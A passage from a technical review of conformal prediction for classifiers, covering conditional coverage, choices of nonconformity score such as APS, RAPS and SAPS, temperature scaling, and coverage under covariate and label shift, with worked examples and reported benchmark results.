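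The guarantee then holds for each cluster, but it holds for each class only if all classes in a cluster have the same score distribution, which is unlikely to be exactly true. On four image datasets with 100 to 1,000 classes, clustering usually gave better class-wise coverage than existing methods when examples were scarce. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) also describes clustering as the better choice when each class has few calibration examples. Clustering is a sensible compromise for a problem like ImageNet, but a user who needs a strict guarantee for one dangerous class should collect enough examples to give that class its own threshold.

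### Groups that overlap

Using a separate threshold for each group does not work directly when groups overlap. A 70-year-old woman belongs to both "women" and "over 65", which may have different thresholds. Barber and colleagues propose using the highest threshold among all the sufficiently large groups that contain the input. This maintains coverage for each of those groups, but the prediction sets can be much larger than necessary.

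Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, fit all the groups together. They replace the single threshold with the sum of a baseline shared by all inputs and an adjustment for each group that contains the input. They choose these numbers by minimising a loss that depends on how far each calibration score lies from its threshold. At a target of 90%, a score above its threshold adds nine times as much to the loss as a score the same distance below. With only the baseline, the result is the ordinary conformal threshold. As in full conformal prediction, the fit includes the new input with a candidate score.

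If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, coverage in each group G is at least 1 − α. If the scores are also continuous, it is at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / [(n + 1) · P(X ∈ G)]

With ten groups, 5,000 calibration examples and a target of 90%, coverage in a group that makes up 20% of the population is between 90% and 91%. For a group that makes up 1%, the upper bound exceeds 100%. Coverage is still at least 90%, but the sets for this group could be much larger than necessary.

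The method can also make adjustments that vary smoothly, for example with a patient's age. But if the fit has as many adjustable parameters as examples, it can match every score exactly, and the method returns every possible answer. Gibbs and colleagues therefore penalise very flexible fits. Coverage may then differ from the target, but the method also estimates by how much. This is weaker than a guarantee but more useful than an infinitely wide interval. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to groups defined by the input and label together.

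The analyst still has to choose the groups. Zhou and colleagues propose basing them on a second model that predicts whether the classifier will be right, for example by separating inputs with a predicted accuracy above 70% from the rest. This suits cases where nobody knows in advance which inputs are hard. However, the guarantee weakens for inputs that the second model puts in the wrong group.

### Coverage among sets of one label

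A prediction set with a single label looks like a confident answer, but the guarantee does not control how often such sets are right. The reason is easiest to see with two classes. A set with both labels always contains the true one, and an empty set never does. All three of these results on 1,000 inputs have exactly 90% coverage:

| Empty sets | One label | Both labels | One-label sets that are right |
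|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 0 | 900 (94.7%) |
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 400 (80%) |
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 0 (0%) |

If no sets are empty, every miss must come from a one-label set. Let s be the share of inputs with one label. With marginal coverage of exactly 1 − α, the share of one-label sets that are right is

1 − α/s

This can't exceed 1 − α. If overall coverage stays at 90%, the single labels must be less reliable the more often the procedure returns both labels. Empty sets have the opposite effect because they account for some of the misses. Mehrtens and colleagues describe the extreme case in the last row, where the classifier is wrong every time the procedure returns a single label.

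With more than two classes, sets with several labels can also miss the true label, so one-label sets can be right more often than the target coverage even if no sets are empty. Suppose 600 of 1,000 sets have one label, and 570 of those are right. Of the other 400 sets, 330 contain the true label. Coverage is then 95% for the one-label sets, 82.5% for the others and 90% overall.

Mehrtens and colleagues observed this pattern with photographs of seven skin conditions. Their networks were 78% accurate, and they calibrated on 500 images. Marginal coverage was close to the target, but coverage among one-label sets was above it. They attribute this to the network's already higher confidence on easier images, not to the conformal procedure. Anyone who plans to act only on one-label sets should therefore measure the accuracy of those sets separately.

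### Measuring conditional coverage

The basic check is to divide a labelled test set into groups and count how often each group's prediction sets contain the true label. The groups can be based on patient attributes, true classes or set sizes, and each choice can reveal a different problem. In the study of skin conditions, coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for all six other conditions, including melanoma.

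A common summary is the coverage gap, the average absolute difference between each group's coverage and the target. Estimating it reliably requires many test examples per group. If every group's true coverage were exactly at a 90% target, the measured gap would still average about 5 percentage points by chance with 20 test examples per group, and about 0.8 points with 1,000.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes worst-slab coverage as a search for a slice of the input space that has low coverage and contains at least a minimum share of the inputs. This measure does not require groups chosen in advance. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues warn in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) that it exaggerates failures when test data are scarce. The search picks the worst slice it can find, and some slices have low measured coverage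 by chance.

Braun and colleagues propose training a second classifier to predict, from the input alone, whether the prediction set contains the true label. If every input has 90% coverage, no classifier can do better on average than always predicting a 90% chance, so if one does better on examples outside its training data, coverage must vary between inputs.

In the opening example, always predicting 0.9 gives a mean squared error of 0.09. A perfect second classifier would predict 1 for easy inputs and 0.5 for hard ones, with an error of 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. The improvement of 0.04 equals the average squared difference between each input's coverage and the target. A variant of the measure estimates the average absolute difference, which here is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points.

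In a simulated example, Braun and colleagues used a small neural network as the second classifier. They estimated that standard conformal prediction's coverage for individual inputs was off by about 7.6 percentage points on average. The estimate was closer to zero for a method designed to adapt to the input. Apart from sampling error, these estimates can only be too low, because an imperfect classifier misses some of the variation. A high estimate is therefore good evidence that coverage is uneven, but a low one may only mean that the second classifier was too weak to detect it.

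## How the choice of score shapes the sets

The coverage guarantee holds for any nonconformity score, even a random number, so it gives no reason to prefer one score to another. The choice still affects how large the prediction sets are and whether they grow for harder inputs.

Efficiency means a small average set size at a given coverage, and adaptivity means larger sets for harder inputs. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a procedure that returns five classes for every photograph. It could reach the target coverage, but nobody could tell from the set size which photographs are hard.

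The two aims can conflict. The review *Set-valued classification* (2021) points out that a limit on errors can apply on average or at every input, and that each version has its own optimal sets. The first two scores below correspond to these two versions.

### The probability score

The score used so far is one minus the probability of the label, or 1 − p_y(x).

In *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman prove that if the probabilities are right, this score gives the smallest average set size of any rule with the same marginal coverage. Adding a label to a set increases its size by one and raises the coverage for that input by the label's probability. Adding the most probable labels first, whichever inputs they belong to, therefore reaches the target coverage with the fewest labels.

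Suppose outputs A, B and C are equally common and their probabilities are right. Marginal coverage of 90% then takes labels whose probabilities sum to 2.70 across the three outputs. The seven most probable labels are exactly enough: one from A, two from B and all four from C. The lowest of the seven has a probability of 0.23, so the threshold is 0.77. (In the earlier worked example, the calibration scores gave a threshold of 0.72, and the set for C was empty.)

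The weakness of this score is that coverage varies between classes. In this example, it is 90% for A, 80% for B and 100% for C. Coverage can be much lower for rare classes. Sadinle and colleagues describe two overlapping classes, one of which makes up 95% of the population. Inputs in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the means are 2 apart. At a marginal coverage of 96%, the optimal sets contain the true class for 99% of inputs from the common class but only 32% of inputs from the rare one.

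### Adaptive prediction sets

Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, attribute the uneven coverage to using one probability cutoff for both easy and hard inputs. Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets (APS), starts from the summing rule in the first section, which adds labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches 1 − α. That rule can miss the target coverage when the probabilities are wrong, so the conformal step replaces 1 − α with a threshold learned from the calibration set. If the total has to reach 0.93 for the prediction sets to contain the true label for 90% of calibration examples, the threshold is about 0.93.

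Let r be the rank of label y in the output, and p₍ⱼ₎ the j-th largest probability. The adaptive score is

s(x, y) = p₍₁₎ + … + p₍ᵣ₋₁₎ + u · p₍ᵣ₎

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn once for each input. The random term prevents the sets from overshooting the target. For output B, the first two labels sum to 0.80 and the first three to 0.95, so no fixed set has exactly 90% coverage. At a threshold of 0.90, the third label enters only if 0.80 + 0.15u is at most 0.90, which happens two thirds of the time. Coverage is then 0.80 + ⅔ × 0.15 = 0.90.

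If the probabilities are right, the threshold is about 0.90 with a large calibration set. The two scores then compare as follows:

| Output | Probability score (threshold 0.77): size | Coverage | Adaptive score (threshold 0.90): average size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90% | 1.00 | 90% |
| B | 2 | 80% | 2.67 | 90% |
| C | 4 | 100% | 3.57 | 90% |
| Average | 2.33 | 90% | 2.41 | 90% |

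Equal coverage adds only 0.08 labels per input here. Romano and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated data with ten classes. Even with the true probabilities, the probability score's worst-slab coverage was well below 90%, while the adaptive score reached the target with slightly larger sets. On handwritten digits, the adaptive score also reached the target when a neural network estimated the probabilities. When a random forest estimated them, every method fell short, which Romano and colleagues attribute to poor probability estimates.

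Some software omits the random term and uses the whole sum up to and including y, which can produce empty sets for the most confident outputs. At a threshold of 0.93, a label with a probability of 0.97 scores 0.97 and is excluded, as are all less probable labels. Angelopoulos and Bates avoid this by also including the label that brings the sum up to the threshold. At the same threshold, the sets for A, B and C then have two, three and four labels instead of one, two and three.

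### Penalising unlikely labels

Adaptive prediction sets can become very large when there are many classes. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes them as much larger than the sets from the probability score. They grow because of the long tail of tiny probabilities. Suppose a network gives 0.88 to one of 1,000 classes and spreads the other 0.12 evenly over the rest. If each label's score is the sum of the ranked probabilities from the largest down to its own, a threshold of 0.93 admits 417 labels.

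Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the order of the labels in this tail is mostly random. If the true class of even a few per cent of the calibration examples lies deep in the tail, the threshold has to be high enough to reach it, and the sets for other inputs grow too. Their remedy, regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), adds a penalty to the adaptive score:

penalty = λ · max(0, r − k)

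Here k is the number of labels exempt from the penalty, and λ is the extra score for each rank beyond k. With k = 5 and λ = 0.01, the prediction set for the output above would contain 16 labels even if the penalty raised the threshold to 1.00.

The scores were tested on ImageNet with a coverage target of 90%, using 20,000 photographs for calibration and 20,000 for testing. The "fixed size" procedure returns the same number of top classes for every photograph, apart from a random adjustment of one label to meet the target exactly.

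| Network | Fixed size | Adaptive | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 2.4 | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 2.6 | 10.4 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.1 | 12.3 | 2.6 |
| Inception | 6.3 | 89.1 | 5.3 |

On average, the adaptive sets were several times larger than sets of a fixed size, so their adaptivity came at a high price. The regularised sets were smaller than both, but a strong penalty makes them less adaptive. With k = 5 and λ = 1, no set has more than about five labels, however hard the photograph. The next table gives the coverage among sets of each size for ResNet-152:

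| Set size | No penalty | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 88% | 88% | 89% | 93% |
| 2 to 3 | 91% | 91% | 92% | 94% |
| 4 to 6 | 91% | 91% | 92% | 83% |
| 7 to 10 | 93% | 93% | 91% | – |
| 11 to 100 | 94% | 93% | 86% | – |
| 101 to 1,000 | 97% | 90% | – | – |
| Average size | 11.2 | 7.2 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

Without a penalty, the largest sets contain the true class more often than necessary. With the strongest penalty, the hardest photographs all get sets of four to six labels, and only 83% of those sets contain the true class. Since a light penalty gives the most even coverage and a strong one gives the smallest sets, an analyst has to decide which matters more and tune λ on examples outside the calibration set.

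Exactly equal coverage for every input is not always desirable. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that if a photograph fully determines its label, a perfect classifier would have to return an empty set 10% of the time to have exactly 90% coverage for every photograph.

### Keeping only the maximum probability

If the small probabilities are mostly noise, a score might do better without them. *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (Huang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing every probability in the adaptive score with the same constant, so that the score depended only on the labels' ranks. For the Inception network on ImageNet, the average set size fell from 88.2 to 6.3.

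A score based only on ranks gives small sets on average, but their size hardly adapts to the difficulty of the input. Suppose the true class is among a network's top two labels for 88% of inputs and among its top three for 92%. With a coverage target of 90%, every input gets either the top two or the top three labels, with the choice made at random, so an easy photograph gets as many labels on average as a hard one.

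Huang and colleagues therefore restored one probability, the largest. Their sorted adaptive prediction sets (SAPS) use the score

s(x, y) = u · p₍₁₎ if y is the most probable label

s(x, y) = p₍₁₎ + (r − 2 + u) · λ for every other label

With λ = 0.15 and u = 0.5, the scores of the four labels are 0.45, 0.98, 1.13 and 1.28 for output A, and 0.14, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.65 for output C. At a threshold of 0.80, the prediction set for A contains one label and the set for C contains all four. A high maximum softmax probability raises the scores of all the other labels, which keeps them out of the set.

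Across twelve classifiers on ImageNet, the average set size at a target coverage of 90% was 20.95 labels for the adaptive score, 3.29 for the regularised score and 2.98 for the sorted score. Including more of the probabilities in the sorted score usually made the sets larger. For ResNeXt-101, the average rose from 1.80 labels with only the largest probability to 2.42 with the five largest. The maximum softmax probability therefore contains most of these outputs' useful information about difficulty, even when it does not match the accuracy. But if a network is highly confident in a wrong label, the sorted score produces a small set that misses the true label.

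### Changes that leave the sets the same

Replacing every score s with g(s) leaves the sets the same if g is a fixed, strictly increasing function, as in the earlier change from 1 − p to −ln p. The calibration scores stay in the same order, so the threshold, which is the k-th smallest, changes from q to g(q). The new set includes a label if g(s) ≤ g(q), which is true exactly when s ≤ q.

For example, squaring the probability scores changes the threshold from 0.72 to 0.52 and the scores for output B from 0.55, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.95 to 0.30, 0.42, 0.72 and 0.90. Only the first two labels are below the threshold, so the set is unchanged. Some forms of miscalibration therefore don't affect the sets. If a network output the square root of every correct probability, its probabilities would be too high, but the probability score would produce the same sets.

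Temperature scaling is not a change of this kind when there are three or more classes. The new probability of a label depends on all the logits of the input, so two labels with equal probabilities in different outputs can end up with different ones. Take the most probable label in each of these outputs:

| Output | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
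| 0.52, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

The second output has the higher probability before scaling and the lower one afterwards. If these are calibration examples and the top label is correct in both, the order of their scores reverses, which can change the threshold and the sets. With two classes, the new probability depends only on the old one, so the sets from the probability score stay the same.

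### Better probability calibration can enlarge the sets

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* that applying temperature scaling before the conformal step usually makes adaptive sets larger. Analysts often apply it because they expect better probabilities to give better sets. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 at a target of 90%, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error from 8.8% to 3.6%, but the average set size rose from 4.91 to 6.69 for the adaptive score and from 2.56 to 3.58 for the regularised one. Five other methods of improving probability calibration also enlarged the sets at this target.

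On ImageNet, a temperature of 1.14 reduced the same architecture's expected calibration error from 4.4% to 3.0% but increased the average adaptive set from 9.1 to 12.3 labels. A temperature of 0.705, which makes the network more confident, reduced the average to 4.8 labels but clearly worsened calibration. Xi and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 47.8% at that temperature, which looks too high because an overconfident network that is right about three quarters of the time can overstate its accuracy by only about 25 points.

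*On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024) explains why this happens. The paper proves that a temperature above 1 lowers the sum of the r largest probabilities for every r below the number of classes, unless all the probabilities are equal. The scores and the threshold therefore both fall, and the sets grow if the scores of typical inputs fall further than the threshold. This is likely, because hard examples tend to determine the threshold, and their fairly even outputs change least with temperature.

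The running examples show this if the score is the whole sum and the threshold comes from a calibration example with output B whose true label is ranked third. Scaling with T = 2 lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.88. The sum of the two largest probabilities in output A falls from 0.96, just above the old threshold, to 0.81, which is below the new one. The set for A therefore grows from one label to two, while the sets for B and C still have three labels each.

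In Dabah and Tirer's experiments with another ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the larger sets also had more even coverage across classes. The "class gap" below is the average difference from 90% coverage over the 5% of classes with the largest differences.

| Score | Average size before and after scaling | Class gap before and after, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.62, 1.57 | 13.9, 12.9 |
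| Adaptive | 5.31, 9.14 | 12.6, 9.0 |
| Regularised | 2.88, 4.96 | 11.7, 7.9 |

Xi and colleagues reached a different conclusion about even coverage because they grouped inputs by set size instead of class. On ImageNet, the coverage of adaptive sets was usually most even at temperatures below 1, so ordinary temperature scaling made it less even. Anyone who tunes the temperature for even coverage therefore has to decide first which groups matter.

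The effect of temperature scaling on set size also depends on the score. It made little difference with the probability score. For the sorted score, Huang and colleagues found that the temperature with the lowest expected calibration error, 1.3 for a ResNet-152, also gave the smallest sets. The sorted score uses the largest probability but none of the smaller ones, so it may benefit from a more accurate maximum probability without adding extra low-probability labels to the sets.

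Dabah and Tirer recommend using one temperature for the probabilities that users see and another for building the sets, since no single temperature suits every purpose. The second should not be extremely low. Xi and colleagues found that adaptive sets grew again at temperatures below about 0.2, because the computer rounded tiny probabilities to zero, which made the labels in the tail indistinguishable.

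### Using information that softmax discards

All of these scores use only the softmax output and sometimes a random number, so they do not distinguish between two inputs with the same output. If the network is wrongly confident about one of them, that input's prediction set is misleadingly small. The conformal step can restore marginal coverage by raising the threshold for all inputs, but it does not identify which confident outputs are wrong.

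*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, by Attar and colleagues, illustrates the problem with two CIFAR-100 images. A ResNet-56 classified one correctly with a confidence of 1.0 and misclassified the other with 0.998, ranking the true class 27th. The true class therefore had a probability below 0.0001, so a set based on the probability score would include it only if the cutoff were that low.

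The logits of the two images differed much more than their probabilities. Attar and colleagues summarise the logits by the negative energy:

E(x) = ln[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

Adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but raises E by 5, so E reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. E was 32.49 for the correctly classified image and 14.08 for the other. Across the CIFAR-100 test images, E also tended to be lower when the true class had a worse rank.

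To use this information, they multiply an existing score by a factor that grows with E:

new score = s(x, y) · (1/β) · ln[1 + exp(β · E(x))]

The constant β is positive, and the factor is almost equal to E when βE is large. Multiplying all of an input's scores by this factor has the same effect as dividing its threshold by the factor. The misclassified image therefore gets a threshold about 2.3 times as high as the other image's (32.49/14.08) and can have a larger set. Because the factor varies between inputs, it changes the order of scores across inputs and therefore the sets. The coverage guarantee still holds because the same fixed formula applies to calibration and new examples.

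The average set sizes for the ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, without and with energy, were:

| Score | α = 0.10 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 3.17, 3.16 | 6.91, 6.49 | 25.79, 22.90 |
| Regularised | 3.13, 3.13 | 8.17, 6.18 | 30.88, 23.63 |
| Sorted | 2.87, 2.87 | 7.47, 5.94 | 29.80, 22.90 |

Energy made almost no difference at a target of 90%, but at 95% it reduced the average regularised set from 8.17 labels to 6.18. This is probably because a 90% target allows the sets to miss most of the confident mistakes, while higher targets require them to cover more. On ImageNet, energy slightly enlarged the adaptive sets at 90%, from 1.60 labels to 1.66, but reduced them at 99%, from 39.1 to 32.9. The 1.60 is far below the 9.1 and 12.3 reported elsewhere for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so set sizes are comparable only within a study.

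Energy also enlarged the sets for unfamiliar inputs. When Attar and colleagues gave the CIFAR-100 network photographs of places, using energy increased the average size of the regularised sets at a 90% target from 3.7 labels to 5.5, and that of the adaptive sets from 6.2 to 86.8 of the 100 labels. The adaptive sets grew so much because an adaptive score is at most 1 before it is multiplied by the energy factor, so every label enters the set if the factor for that input is below the threshold.

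However, Hein and colleagues showed that the logits of ReLU networks can keep growing as an input moves away from the training data. If the largest logit grows, so does the energy score E, and a very unusual input can then look more familiar than an ordinary one. It would get a lower threshold and a smaller set, although its set should be larger.

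## Coverage under distribution shift and methods that restore it

Split conformal prediction computes its threshold once, from the calibration set. If the data distribution later shifts, the scores of the true labels change but the threshold does not. Coverage is then the fraction of new true-label scores at or below the old threshold, and the method has no mechanism for keeping that fraction near the target.

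In the earlier example, the classifier's prediction sets always contain the true class for easy inputs but only half the time for hard ones. When 20% of inputs are hard, coverage is 90%. If a shift raises that share to 60%, coverage drops to 0.40 × 100% + 0.60 × 50% = 70%, although coverage within each kind of input is unchanged.

A larger calibration set from the old distribution would not restore 90% coverage. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* describes a shift in the new data as a fixed map applied to the Beta distribution of coverage. In this example, the map takes 90% to 70%, so with more calibration examples, coverage on the new data varies less between calibration sets but approaches 70%.

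### How far coverage can move

Let P and Q be the distributions of the true label's score in the old and the new data. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event A:

TV(P, Q) = max_A |P(A) − Q(A)|

One such event is that a score is at or below the threshold q. For any given threshold, coverage on the new data therefore differs from coverage on the old data by at most TV(P, Q). If the new example is independent of the calibration set, averaging over calibration sets gives

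coverage on new data ≥ 1 − α − TV(P, Q)

In the example above, the share of hard inputs rises by 40 percentage points, so the distance is at most 0.40 and the bound guarantees coverage of at least 50%. Actual coverage is 70%, because half of the additional hard inputs still score below the threshold. Coverage falls by the full distance only if all the probability that shifts moves from below the threshold to above it. Computing the distance requires labels from the new data, because the scores are computed from the true labels.

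Total variation distance doesn't measure how far the scores move. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) instead assume that a shift changes each score by at most some amount d. Coverage on the new data is then at least the share of old scores at or below q − d, where q is the threshold. In the worked example, 18 of the 19 calibration scores are at or below the threshold of 0.72, and 16 are at or below 0.62. A shift that raises scores by at most 0.10 can therefore push only two more of these examples above the threshold.

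A shift can also raise coverage. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) describes a simulation in which the input x lies between 0 and 1 and the outcome is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 + x. The score is the absolute value of the outcome, so every input gets the same interval. With evenly spread inputs, 500 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the threshold was 2.51. When new inputs came mostly from the lower half of the range, where outcomes vary less, coverage rose from 90.0% to 94.6%. A threshold computed for the new inputs would have been 2.13, so the old intervals were 18% wider than necessary. The reverse shift, from mostly low inputs to evenly spread ones, would lower coverage to about 84%.

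### Measured losses

Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, measured the loss of coverage for image classifiers. They computed thresholds for 90% coverage from half of the ImageNet validation photographs and applied them unchanged to several shifted datasets. ImageNet-R contains drawings, cartoons and other renderings of ImageNet classes. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The table gives coverage and average set size for the most accurate of their six networks, a Vision Transformer. The four rows for distorted photographs are averages over several strengths of distortion.

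| Test images | Accuracy | Probability score | Adaptive score | Regularised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.6% | 90.0%, 1.19 | 90.0%, 4.64 | 89.9%, 1.54 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 74.0% | 80.5%, 1.22 | 87.7%, 9.10 | 84.3%, 1.89 |
| Changed brightness | 79.3% | 85.6%, 1.22 | 89.9%, 8.26 | 87.8%, 1.78 |
| Gaussian noise | 67.4% | 72.8%, 1.16 | 91.2%, 34.06 | 81.7%, 2.65 |
| Motion blur | 66.6% | 71.8%, 1.16 | 89.4%, 27.10 | 80.1%, 2.56 |
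| Changed contrast | 65.1% | 68.2%, 1.04 | 91.3%, 82.53 | 79.4%, 3.20 |
| ImageNet-R | 56.8% | 58.1%, 0.95 | 83.6%, 27.47 | 67.9%, 3.20 |
| ImageNet-A | 43.1% | 48.6%, 1.20 | 80.3%, 16.39 | 63.6%, 3.13 |

On ImageNet-R, prediction sets built with the probability score for 90% coverage contained the true class for only 50% to 58% of images across the six networks. Even on ImageNet-V2, an attempt to reproduce ImageNet, coverage fell by about 10 points. The adaptive score lost much less coverage, but its sets became many times larger. Training a network to produce small sets did not make it more robust. With a target of 99%, coverage on ImageNet-V2 was 97% with and without such training.

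These networks are now old, but tests from 2026 show similar losses in coverage. Siahkali and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, then changed the appearance of the test images and added noise. At a target of 80%, coverage was 76% under the mildest shift they report and 30% under the strongest.

Coverage also falls under distribution shift in regression. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven datasets at a target coverage of 95%. With randomly split data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of test points on every dataset. Under conditions absent from the training data, such as concrete older than any training sample or a power plant on hotter days, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always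 return a finite interval. The researchers found no systematic difference in how these methods ranked, so ordinary conformal prediction had no clear advantage over ensembles or Bayesian networks under these shifts.

### Why the sets can stay small

In the table above, the Vision Transformer's prediction sets based on the probability score shrank from an average of 1.19 labels on ImageNet to 0.95 on ImageNet-R, while coverage fell from 90% to 58%. This can happen because set size depends only on the network's outputs and the old threshold, not on whether its predictions are correct.

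A shift can lead to small sets that exclude the true label for two reasons. First, the network may be confident in a wrong class. At the worked example's threshold of 0.72, output A gets a one-label set whether or not that label is correct. Second, the probabilities may be spread so evenly that no label reaches the cutoff and the set is empty, as with output C. If outputs A and B are equally common before a shift, and A and C are equally common after it, the average set size falls from 1.5 labels to 0.5, even though the network has become less certain.

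The adaptive score gives large sets when the output probabilities are nearly equal. This explains the contrast row in the table, where adaptive sets averaged 82.5 labels and sets from the probability score averaged only 1.04.

On CIFAR-10 images with the strongest noise shift, the average prediction set had 0.83 labels, far fewer than it needed for 80% coverage. When Siahkali and colleagues computed a new threshold from labelled noisy images, coverage returned to 80% and the average set grew to 5.06 of the ten labels.

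Computing a new threshold in this way is the most reliable fix. It requires only enough labelled examples from the new distribution, and the usual guarantee then holds for further examples from that distribution. The methods below are for cases where such labels are missing, scarce or late, and most replace the labels with an assumption about the shift.

### Weighting by the likelihood ratio

For covariate shift, which leaves the relation between input and label unchanged, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proved that weighting the calibration scores restores the coverage guarantee. The weights use the likelihood ratio

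w(x) = density of x in the new data / density of x in the calibration data

For a new input x, calibration example i has the weight

p_i = w(X_i) / [w(X₁) + … + w(X_n) + w(x)]

The threshold is the smallest calibration score t for which the examples with scores at or below t have a combined weight of at least 1 − α. If the combined weight of all n examples is less than 1 − α, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every label. With equal weights, the method is the ordinary conformal rule.

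The weights replace the equal probabilities used in one step of the original proof. Suppose someone knows the n + 1 examples but not which of them is the new one. If the examples are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability that example i is the new one is proportional to w(X_i), because an input that is more common in the new data than in the calibration data is more likely to be the new one.

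Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the weighting with a population of two groups. As a numerical example, suppose 80% of the photographs were taken by day and 20% by night when the calibration set was collected, and the shares are now 60% and 40%. The ratio of the new share to the old is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 for day photographs and 0.40/0.20 = 2 for night photographs. Of the 19 calibration scores in the worked example, suppose the four at 0.35, 0.63, 0.72 and 0.88 come from night photographs and the other 15 from day photographs. The ratios for all 19 scores then sum to 15 × 0.75 + 4 × 2 = 19.25.

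At a target of 80%, the ordinary threshold is 0.55. For a new night photograph, the ratios, including its own, sum to 21.25, so the ratios for scores at or below the threshold must sum to at least 80% of that, which is 17.0. The ratios for scores up to 0.63 sum to 15.25, and those for scores up to 0.72 sum to 17.25, so the threshold rises to 0.72. It is also 0.72 for a new day photograph. With this threshold, the set for output B has two labels instead of one.

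Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data to make some inputs more common, so they knew the true ratio. At a target of 90%, average coverage over 5,000 random splits was 90.2% without the shift, 82.2% with it and 90.8% after weighting.

Coverage varied more between splits after weighting, because examples with large weights dominate the threshold. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

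effective size = [Σ w(X_i)]² / Σ w(X_i)²

In the photograph case, the 19 examples have an effective size of about 15. If the share of night photographs rose to 80%, the effective size would fall to 6. With a 90% target, every new night photograph would then get a prediction set containing every label, because its own share of the total weight, 17%, would exceed the 10% error level.

A large ratio is less harmful if it affects few inputs. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) describes a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the old population and 1% of the new one. The ratio is about 21 in this subgroup and 0.99 elsewhere. Earlier bounds on the coverage of a single calibration set used the largest ratio, so in this example they in effect treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller. Pournaderi shows that, at an error level of 5%,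 the maximum in the main term can be replaced by the average ratio over the 5% of new inputs where it is highest, which is 5.2 in this example.

In practice, the analyst has to estimate the ratio, usually by training a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. The ratio is proportional to r/(1 − r), where r is the classifier's probability that an input is new. The constant of proportionality cancels in the weights, and the estimate requires no new labels. Pournaderi cites a result by Lei and Candès that an error in the ratio lowers coverage by at most half the error's average absolute size over the old inputs. If the analyst in the example estimated the new share of night photographs as 30% instead of 40%, coverage would fall by at most 10 percentage points.

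Weighted conformal prediction cannot provide useful sets when the new inputs lie outside the range of the calibration data. Lawal and colleagues found that it returned infinite intervals for 98% of test points on the datasets that required extrapolation. Exact density ratios produced infinite intervals just as often as estimated ones, so the cause was the small effective sample size rather than estimation error. An infinite interval at least makes the failure visible, but the few finite intervals were not always reliable. On the concrete dataset, the finite intervals covered only 67% of their test points, against a target of 95%.

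A change in the relation between input and label is more dangerous, because it may not be detectable from the inputs. Two of the datasets had such a change. In one, jet engines developed a new kind of fault, and in the other, an air-quality sensor went from autumn into winter. The new inputs resembled the old ones, so the weighting produced finite intervals even though its guarantee no longer applied.

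### When class frequencies change

Label shift, which changes only how common the classes are, can also lower coverage. Suppose a flu classifier's prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 98% of flu patients and 82% of the others. Coverage is 90% in winter, when half the patients have flu, but 83.6% in summer, when one in ten has it.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, correct for this with ratios of class frequencies:

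w(y) = frequency of class y in the new data / frequency of class y in the calibration data

p_i(y) = w(Y_i) / [w(Y₁) + … + w(Y_n) + w(y)]

The label of the new input is unknown, so the procedure computes a separate threshold for each candidate label y. In the flu example, the ratio is 0.10/0.50 = 0.2 for flu and 0.90/0.50 = 1.8 for everything else. If the ratios are correct, coverage is at least 1 − α.

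An analyst can estimate the new frequencies without new labels. Suppose that on old labelled data the classifier predicts flu for 90% of flu patients and 20% of the others. These rates stay the same under label shift. If it now predicts flu for 27% of patients, the share f who have flu must satisfy

0.90 f + 0.20 (1 − f) = 0.27

so f is 10%. The estimate is poor if the classifier barely separates the classes. With rates of 50% and 45%, an error of one percentage point in the share of flu predictions would change f by 20 points.

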